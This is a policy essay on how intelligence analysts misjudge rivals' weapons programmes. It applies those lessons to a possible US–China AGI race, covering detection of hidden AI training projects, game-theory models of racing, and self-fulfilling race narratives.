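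Saddam had also obstructed inspectors for years, and analysts assumed he was hiding something. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of how intelligence agencies judge nuclear programmes, he was deliberately keeping Iran unsure about his weapons. A weak dictator who feared his neighbour had almost as much reason to obstruct inspectors as one with a secret arsenal, so the obstruction was much weaker evidence of hidden weapons than analysts thought. United Nations nuclear inspectors returned in November 2002 and reported the following March that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States still invaded that month. In 2004 US investigators concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had had no significant stockpiles.

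### A programme behind a civilian front

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. It then greatly expanded its own germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

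The best clue to the Soviet germ weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, and the US government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Americans did not grasp how large the programme was. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because its generals saw little use for them, and many Americans assumed that Soviet generals felt the same.

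Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, corrected the error when he defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the network. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had once found the meat story plausible, led a study showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

Soviet scientists had misjudged the Americans too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later recalled that he and his colleagues had thought the United States was lying when it renounced biological weapons in 1969. He changed his mind only after visiting the abandoned American sites in 1991.

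Analysts can also know that a programme exists but misjudge its speed. As the Second World War ended, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Groves expected it to take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never have one. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949. Houghton contrasts this failure with the centralised effort against Germany, but Groves had run that effort, and his estimate was further off than the agencies'. Part of the difficulty was finding spies who could understand what they saw. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the search for Germany's bomb, remarked that "a Mata Hari with a Ph.D. in physics is rare", according to War on the Rocks.

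### How often the estimates go wrong

Famous failures may misrepresent the whole record. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American estimates of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. An early version of their study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), finds that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. It considers policy, culture, organisations and institutions as explanations for the errors, and finds that the overestimates were mainly due to policy. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports overestimates in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

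Montgomery uses North Korea as an example of policy influencing analysts' assessments. During the diplomacy of the 1990s, American analysts generally thought North Korea could make a few bombs from plutonium. As relations worsened in the early 2000s, they warned of a second route to the bomb through enriched uranium, a claim Montgomery considered dubious when Koch interviewed him in 2010. That November, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The plant shows that a warning can suit a government's policy and still have some basis in fact, though it does not prove that the earlier warnings were right about size or timing.

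Alex Bollfrass's archival research led him to a very different conclusion. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time, while agencies in continental Europe were wrong about half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He regards Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

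The two verdicts probably differ partly because the studies count different things. Montgomery and Mount classify whole countries, and only those thought to have sought a bomb. Bollfrass scores separate estimates, and a high overall score can still include serious failures. If five countries in a hundred have a secret programme, an analyst who always answers "no programme" will be right 95% of the time and miss all five. Only a few states could run an AGI programme at all, so analysts of AI have hardly any easy cases to raise their average.

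Forecasts can improve when analysts find out how earlier ones turned out. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* scores 199 American judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Only 39% of the 1957 judgements were right, compared with 92% in 1960. In the first two years, events that analysts treated as certain happened 43% of the time. Early on, analysts repeatedly misjudged friendly countries such as Canada, Belgium and Japan as planning to build a bomb, but such false alarms became much rarer. New satellites don't explain the improvement, because they mostly photographed other countries, and photographs of India's nuclear sites revealed little about India's intentions.

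Analysts of AGI programmes have had no comparable chance to learn, because no forecast about these programmes has yet proved clearly right or wrong. They may also be overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected some 60,000 judgements by national security officials and found that the officials were overconfident and too often judged false statements to be true. The published version reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

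### Habits behind the errors

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. In September 1962 the CIA's estimates office, led by Sherman Kent, advised that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba because the risk was too great, but the missiles were already arriving. Kent later defended the reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, an essay for the CIA's journal, and in effect blamed Khrushchev for a blunder that no sensible analyst could have predicted.

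India surprised Western analysts in a similar way in May 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* recounts that American and British analysts had assumed India would keep its promise to use the reactor peacefully. But India had said openly that it did not think a "peaceful nuclear explosion" would break the promise. With AI, an American official who thinks AGI will determine the course of the century may find it hard to imagine a Chinese leader who regards AI as something like electricity.

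Worst-case reasoning has a better justification, because overlooking a real programme may be far more harmful than preparing for an imaginary one. If a government thinks overlooking a programme would be ten times as harmful, it should start preparing once the probability passes about 9%. But an analyst who estimates the probability at 9% should still report 9%. If the analyst raises the figure to be safe, and ministers then add their own margin of safety, the government will allow for the same risk twice.

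*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* also examines whether agencies habitually exaggerate nuclear risks. It compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, and finds that a minority were unambiguous overestimates. Expectations of an arms race contributed to some of the overestimates about India, whose rivals were China and Pakistan, but to none of those about Argentina. In July 1965, less than a year after China's first nuclear test, British intelligence overstated how quickly India could test its own bomb. Two countries are a small sample, but the finding is a warning for AI, where many analysts start by assuming there is a race.

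Other estimates are shaped by somebody wanting a particular answer. During the missile gap, the US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, counted more Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the intelligence on Iraq as politicised in both Washington and London. Montgomery's main remedy is to keep intelligence work separate from policy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) would make this difficult by placing the office that tracks rivals' progress inside a possible American AGI project. The office's staff would know the technology well, but their budget might depend on the rival seeming close.

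Analysts also overcorrect. After missing India's preparations for its 1974 nuclear test, they portrayed the country as keener on nuclear weapons than it was. The discoveries in Iraq in 1991 made the later false alarm there easier to believe. After the missile gap turned out not to exist, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low for much of the 1960s, and Wohlstetter (1974) used this record to argue against theories of a runaway arms race. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 surprised many Americans and may have led them to overestimate Chinese AI.

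### Who gains from belief in a race?

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The New Yorker reported the episode. Transformer's 2026 investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites it as an example of how American technology firms promoted the idea of an AI race.

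Companies have used the race to ask for several things:

- **Less regulation.** Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign claiming that a 2024 Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".
- **Defence contracts.** Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.
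- **Help with building and data.** OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times. It uses the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules.

Investors can also profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and expand the power supply. Soon afterwards he started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

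These interests do not all favour the same account of the race. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so it gains if officials think of the race as a contest for market share rather than for AGI. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's policy towards China.

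A claim can be true even when the people making it stand to gain from it. The Air Force's interest in a larger budget did not change how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and satellites could count them. Transformer accepts that some people who warn of a race are sincere. It also reports that China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This supports their case slightly, though the wording is cautious and the term remains ambiguous.

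Altman's claim, much like a laboratory head's promise of AGI, was weak evidence, but his motive for making it was not evidence that China had no programme. No public evidence of a Chinese AGI project in 2017 has emerged since.

Officials may also count such a claim as three separate pieces of evidence if a laboratory, an investor and a think tank all repeat it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the US government plays a fairly small part in shaping what people believe about AGI. Companies play a larger part, and they have strong reasons to exaggerate AGI's military importance because this attracts investment.

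### Why AI may be harder to read than missiles

Satellites could settle the argument over the missile gap because ICBM launch sites are large and distinctive. Missiles later became even easier to tell from civilian rockets. The two had similar launch sites in the 1960s, but by the 1970s militaries had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground.

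Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who give this example in the same collection, use two variables to explain why arms control is difficult. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how far the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely when distinguishability is low, and if integration is high, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

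| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Is it widely integrated? | What checking requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships and military aircraft | Usually | Yes | Mostly observation from outside |
| Nuclear technology | Often not | No | Close inspection, which reveals few other secrets |
| AI | Rarely | Yes | Close inspection, which could expose algorithms, data and military weaknesses |

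Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone" for arms control. A government with nothing to hide may still refuse inspections there because they would do it too much harm. A country that refuses AI inspections, for example, may only be protecting its companies. Analysts therefore lose a clue that helped them judge nuclear programmes, where Bollfrass found that they learned a good deal from which restrictions a country refused to accept.

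His other findings also suggest that AI programmes will be difficult to assess. Agencies made more mistakes about large, complex nuclear programmes and about countries that produced nuclear energy. Collecting more information did not seem to solve the problem. International inspections of civilian plants helped, but AI has no equivalent.

However, the dead zone mainly concerns military use, which is much easier to hide than an enormous training project. An air force could adapt a model that plans deliveries to plan bombing raids without changing anything a satellite can see. By contrast, Vaynman and Volpe expect progress towards AGI to be fairly visible, because companies do most of the work and want to publicise it.

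### What a hidden training project would give away

Power use is the hardest thing to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), somewhat less than the servers use at Huawei's Horinger site. Such a cluster normally needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. A determined state could generate the power itself, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. But the largest projects would be much harder to hide. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a cluster of 7.4 gigawatts and reports that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build.

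**Construction** is visible too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones start to look like ordinary buildings. The state could also build a data centre underground. An observer might notice the digging but could not easily tell the data centre from a bunker.

Analysts may be able to see a site without learning its purpose. In the early 1980s Argentina was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium. According to a former Argentine official, an American attaché asked to inspect it after seeing satellite images, and his hosts camouflaged everything and gave him a false tour. The plant was probably not for a bomb, so secrecy alone did not prove that Argentina wanted one. Outsiders face a similar problem with data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting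 America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

Changes in a site's power use could show what kind of work it is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In another, which used measurements from the chips themselves, accuracy fell from 98% to between 43% and 87% when operators disguised the hardest cases. The signal is harder to read from a meter for the whole site, and a foreign agency is unlikely to get even that. But to defeat the paper's own detection method in small-scale tests, operators needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model, which would be a heavy burden for a state short of chips.

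**Chip purchases** leave records with manufacturers and distributors, and very few companies can make advanced chips or their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had located the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could probably do better. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Those chips would be more than enough for a large secret cluster, although most of them may be doing ordinary work. Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies were less accurate about nuclear programmes that relied heavily on imports, even though foreign trade ought to be easier to track.

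Researchers can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, and told Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. If dozens of leading Chinese AI scientists left their companies for an institute that published nothing, the change would deserve similar attention. If a single company stopped publishing, that would be much weaker evidence, because companies have commercial secrets. A defector or whistleblower could explain what the project was for, which satellite images can't show, but the case of the Iraqi informant shows why analysts would still need to check the story.

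Better algorithms weaken the physical clues by reducing the compute needed for a given result. Suppose that a project needs 130 megawatts of computing to reach some capability today, and that this requirement halves every year (an invented rate). After four years it would need about 8 megawatts, just below what satellites can reliably detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. With both improvements, the project would fall below the detection limit in three years.

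The calculation applies to a fixed capability, so it is most worrying when a state wants to copy what others have already achieved. A state trying to reach AGI first would probably combine better algorithms with a huge cluster, since its rivals would have the better algorithms too. It would remain visible for longer than a follower.

Developers are also learning to train one model across many smaller sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies as a challenge for inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute requirement falls. Tracking new chips from the factory would hold up better, but the country that makes them would have to cooperate. China makes some of its own chips, so a foreign agency could not rely on sales records to track them.

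## How does belief in a rival's programme change the race?

A mistake about a rival's intentions does harm only if it changes what a government does. An invented game shows when that happens. Two countries each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the country that is choosing.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
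| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if neither races, because they get the benefits of AI and have time to make it safe. A country that races alone does slightly worse, since haste makes accidents more likely. A country does worst if it holds back while its rival races.

Let p be the probability that the rival races. The expected payoffs are:

restraint: 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p

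racing: 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p

Restraint is better when 4 − 4p is greater than 3 − p, so it is better when p, the probability that the rival races, is below one third. The threshold is below one half because wrongly holding back loses twice as much as wrongly racing. A government that holds back against a rival who races gets 0 instead of 2, while one that races against a rival who would have held back gets 3 instead of 4.

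Game theorists call a game with payoffs in this order a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and any hunter who doubts the others leaves to catch a hare alone.

Evidence about intentions is most useful to a government whose estimate is close to the threshold. In the earlier invented examples, some evidence lowered an analyst's estimate from 20% to about 10%, and pooled chips raised it to 75%. If those were estimates of p, the fall to 10% would not change the government's choice, because restraint was already better at 20%. At 75%, racing would yield 2.25 and restraint only 1. But the earlier figures were for the chance of an AGI programme, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for racing.

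### When intentions stop mattering

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the expected payoff from racing becomes 5 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, or 5 − 3p. This exceeds the expected payoff from restraint by 1 + p, which is always positive, so racing is now better even for a government that is certain its rival will hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back.

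A spy who could reliably report the rival's choice in advance would help a government in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose p, the probability that the rival races, is 40%. In the stag hunt, a government without the spy races and has an expected payoff of 2.6. With the spy, it would hold back 60% of the time for a payoff of 4 and race 40% of the time for a payoff of 2, an average of 3.2. In the prisoner's dilemma, it races whatever the rival does, so its expected payoff is 3.8 with or without the spy.

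People usually think racing alone is worth 5 because they believe AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage. Winning may look better than sharing a peaceful world with a rival if the winner can dominate everyone else for good, but if the loser can catch up in a few years, the winner has taken large risks for a temporary lead. So two officials who agree about China's intentions can still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about what AGI would do for the country that has it.

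A rival's intentions can also stop mattering because racing is too dangerous. If mutual racing in the stag hunt is worth −1, less than letting the rival win, the expected payoff is 3 − 4p from racing and 4 − 4p from restraint, so restraint is better whatever the rival does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives reasons to think the danger is very large. It assumes that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first, and argues that a race would then raise the risks of a great-power war, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy at home. If a government races because the advantage is so large, it can't consistently ignore how its rival would react to losing the race.

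*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in this case between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first make the rivalry worse. Cooperation may become possible only when Root adds growing dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend.

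### Is the prize that large?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing by disputing the payoffs behind the case for it. They first represent the view of someone who favours a race as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then change two of the numbers and ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs.

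Their first change lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because they think a race makes catastrophe more likely. They list five dangers, including a preventive war and a slow transfer of power to machines, and note that technical work on making AI obey its designers would deal directly with only one of them. They also argue that racing makes this technical work harder. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next. And tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use to a developer who cannot risk stopping.

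This change makes mutual racing less attractive, but the dilemma remains because each side still does better by racing, whatever the other does. They therefore also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and this step of the argument depends on the decisive strategic advantage.

Supporters of racing tend to imagine a threshold that gives power over everyone who has not yet reached it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the advantage may depend on the distance between rivals instead. A country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They then give reasons to doubt that any country could get so far ahead:

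- Developers can copy the frontier more cheaply than they can advance it, partly by distilling a leader's models.
- State hackers can steal the trained model itself. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies were at about level two or three in 2025, and only the highest level would keep out a determined, well-funded state.
- Military strength depends partly on having large numbers of weapons, and better software does not build a drone factory overnight.
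- A rival that was about to lose might resort to sabotage or force.

Others share some of these doubts. Contributors to Lawfare argue that competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. An analyst of Chinese technology, writing for the Lowy Institute, found Silicon Valley's views easier to understand after learning the term "decisive strategic advantage", but doubts that anyone will gain such an advantage.

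The best reply to all of these points is the possibility of an intelligence explosion. A six-month lead matters little if AI doubles in capability every two years, because the leader would be only about 19% ahead. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 64 times as capable as its rival. Both rates are invented, and there is no single scale for capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would also make it harder for people to keep control, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. That answer seems right, but it only lowers the value of winning and doesn't show that mutual restraint would be better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their points is conclusive.

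Their final matrix also has a problem. Racing alone and mutual restraint now both yield 3, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone still 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A government with even a 1% doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race, if nothing else changes.

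Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rest most of their case on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. With their final payoffs, restraint is better for a country if racing would raise its rival's probability of racing by more than half, for example from 20% to above 30%. They think the effect is substantial, because a country that sees its rival racing may conclude that it must race too or that mutual restraint has become impossible. They consider it unrealistic that a rival would be certain to race regardless, and they take no position on what a country should do in that case.

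### When everyone is already racing

A government that knows its rival is racing still has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team's capability is set at random between zero and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

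A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. If enmity is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if enmity is 1, it values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

In this model, more enmity always makes the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer because differences in skill then matter more and cutting corners helps less. The surprising result is about information. The table shows the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

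| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because a team that cannot tell whether cutting corners would help is more careful. If μ and enmity are both high, the teams are in most danger when they know everything about each other.

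This is because a leader that knows its rival's capability sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched.

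In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the earlier model's assumption that the higher score always wins, and get a different answer. They let luck play a part, and use "decisiveness" to mean the extent to which a lead guarantees victory. If a country's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is about 55% at a decisiveness of 1 and 88% at 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, their model approaches the earlier one.

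When two states are fairly hostile to each other, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness, the degree to which a capability lead rather than luck settles the race, is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer. Closely matched rivals who know each other's capabilities have the most to gain from cutting corners when a tiny lead settles the race, so their caution also increases fastest when luck begins to matter. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly. The paper predicts that decisiveness will be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and will rise as the remaining steps become clear.

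The atomic bomb is one example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take, and their government was spending heavily and keeping the work secret. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

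The missile gap illustrates the danger of private information. The Americans believed they were far behind the Soviet Union and rushed to build missiles. By 1961 they had 40 to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. The example fits the model loosely, because building many copies of a weapon is different from skimping on the safety of a new one.

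They also find that a state that would otherwise be careful chooses less safety if its rival minds a disaster less. The race is also more dangerous if the eventual loser runs hazardous tests along the way, because the winner then benefits less from its own caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports a more reassuring result from a related model. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, that country does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

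These models don't show that governments should avoid learning about each other's intentions, because the information in them is about capability and every team has already entered the race. Learning that a rival isn't racing could take both countries out of the situation the models describe, but learning that it is racing and only just behind could be the most dangerous news. The best Chinese and American AI models now score almost equally on some public rankings, so an official who thinks the contest is decisive has the information that makes cutting corners tempting.

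A mistaken belief about a rival could also make a state less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, as a question for later research, that a state that does not regard the race as decisive might still cut corners because it thinks its rival does. If so, American speeches about winning everything could make Chinese developers less careful even if nobody in Beijing agrees with them.

### Eight possible worlds

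Governments have to plan before they know what AGI would be worth or whether a rival is racing. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman propose a way to do this. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

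The worlds they number One and Two differ only in what China is doing. In both, superintelligence is possible and hard to copy.

| | World One: China races | World Two: China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| American effort | Possibly a new Manhattan Project, with public money, secrecy and emergency powers over industry | High research spending, but no such mobilisation |
| Pace | As fast as possible, unless the two countries agree to limits | More measured, with room for the United States to slow down by itself |
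| Export controls | As strict as officials can enforce | Protection of chips, trained models and key staff |
| Main task | Reaching the frontier first and preventing loss of control | Using the lead responsibly and keeping allies' trust |

For Sullivan and Feldman, whether the United States should put its economy on something like a war footing therefore depends on how it judges Chinese intentions. In both worlds, though, they want research spending high enough for the United States to build superintelligence. In terms of the game, the choice they recommend for the United States in World Two is closer to racing at a comfortable speed than to holding back.

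World Two, where superintelligence is possible but hard to copy and China holds back, is unstable. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight". But Chinese leaders could foresee this too, and because copying is hard, waiting until then would be too late. If they came to believe that they were in World Two, they would have a strong reason to start racing. Holding back makes more sense in World Four, where superintelligence is possible but easy to copy, because China can let the Americans pay for the breakthroughs and then sell cheap versions and robots to everyone else. Sullivan and Feldman think the case for American restraint is also somewhat stronger in World Four, though they warn that China could be racing in secret.

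The three questions are therefore not independent, which the paper partly acknowledges in saying that China's choice will depend on how it judges the other two. Suppose an analyst gives superintelligence a 50% chance, thinks copying is equally likely to be easy or hard, and puts the chance that China races at 20%. Multiplying these gives World One a probability of 5%. But if China is 60% likely to race when superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, the probability is 15%. An analyst who takes China's present conduct as fixed will underestimate the probability of World One, the most dangerous world.

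### Can a false belief start a race?

In the stag hunt, a false belief that a rival will race can become true when a country acts on it. Suppose neither country plans to race, but American analysts estimate a 40% chance that China will. That is above one third, so the United States races. Chinese leaders see the data centres and the chip controls, conclude that the Americans are racing, and start racing too. Both countries get 2 instead of 4. The American analysts then take China's new programme as evidence that they were right.

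In his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story of a US–China race for global dominance could persuade China to join a race it had not entered. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he writes that the story began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He says its stronger versions come almost entirely from the West and don't match how people in China describe AI. He also thinks the story creates mistrust that makes agreements on AI harder to reach, which would be harmful even if China never raced.

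There is good evidence for the first step in his argument, that American beliefs about AGI affected American policy. A Transformer article whose author wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh describes how three ideas became popular among officials under Biden: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Restricting China's access to chips followed naturally from these ideas. Belief in a race can also influence the race through companies. Sullivan and Feldman observe that when senior officials call AI leadership a national priority, firms and investors expect favourable rules and take bigger risks, perhaps bigger than a slow grant from Congress would prompt.

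There is less evidence for the next step, the effect on people in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it suggests that race talk could spread by weakening those who favour restraint. The same thing happens in Washington, where conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules.

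A collection of essays from Cambridge makes the broader claim that the arms-race idea is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* (2026). The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces the collection, which sets out to challenge that idea, so its agreement with Ó hÉigeartaigh is not surprising.

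The last step, a Chinese decision to race, has not happened yet. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017 and have restricted its access to chips since 2022. Yet by late 2026 Beijing had not pooled its chips, and it was leaving hundreds of thousands of American ones in Hong Kong. American pressure has probably strengthened China's drive to make its own chips, which slows its AI companies now but would help them in a later race. The prophecy has therefore come true only in part, which is somewhat reassuring, but Beijing may react faster to an American laboratory that appears close to AGI than it did to nine years of talk.

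### Would China accelerate anyway?

The obvious objection is that China does not need American speeches to see that AI is valuable. If Leopold Aschenbrenner was right that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously, American restraint would only delay the race, and the United States might lose it.

Some evidence supports the objection. Chinese leaders have reacted to what American AI can do. The Politburo's sentence on general AI came five months after ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Mythos reportedly led Beijing to press its companies to match it. Tencent and Alibaba have greatly increased their spending for commercial reasons. If China is reacting to American progress, more careful language from Washington will not change much while American laboratories keep advancing as fast as they can.

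But timing does not show which cause matters more. Washington announced its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, so almost everything Beijing has done since could be a response to either.

The objection also conflates speeding up AI development to gain its benefits with racing to come first. A country that sees AI improve factories and hospitals will want more of it, but it can enjoy those benefits even if it comes second. It has a reason to race only if coming second would be dangerous. Better AI shows China the benefits, but China's view of the danger depends on what it thinks the winner would do, and American talk of dominance is evidence about what the United States would do if it won. This distinction becomes less useful as AI becomes more powerful, however, because a model that can find weaknesses in any computer system is alarming whatever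 its owner says.

The game can show how strong the objection has to be. If China is 90% likely to race when the United States races, the stag-hunt payoffs give the United States an expected payoff of 3 − 0.9, or 2.1, from racing. Its expected payoff from restraint is 4 × (1 − q), where q is the probability that China races even if the United States holds back. The table gives three values of q.

| Chance that China races if the United States holds back | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from racing | Better choice |
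|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.1 | Restraint |
| 47.5% | 2.1 | 2.1 | Neither |
| 80% | 0.8 | 2.1 | Racing |

The threshold has risen from one third to almost one half, because racing now provokes a rival that might otherwise have held back. Aschenbrenner's supporters would put q near the bottom of the table and Ó hÉigeartaigh presumably near the top. The objectors have to show that China would probably race even if America were visibly holding back, not just that it might accelerate.

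If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the United States' expected payoff from racing is 2.3, and restraint is better only if q is below 42.5%. So even in a prisoner's dilemma, a government can do better by holding back if doing so sufficiently reduces the chance that its rival races. The earlier conclusion that racing is always better depended on the assumption that neither country's choice affected the other's.

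The calculation leaves out when China would start racing. If China would start in 2030 regardless, but American racing would bring that forward to 2027, American restraint would gain three years for safety research and for negotiating ways to check compliance. Those years would be worth less if the United States used them to build an overwhelming lead, since China would then have more to fear when it started racing.

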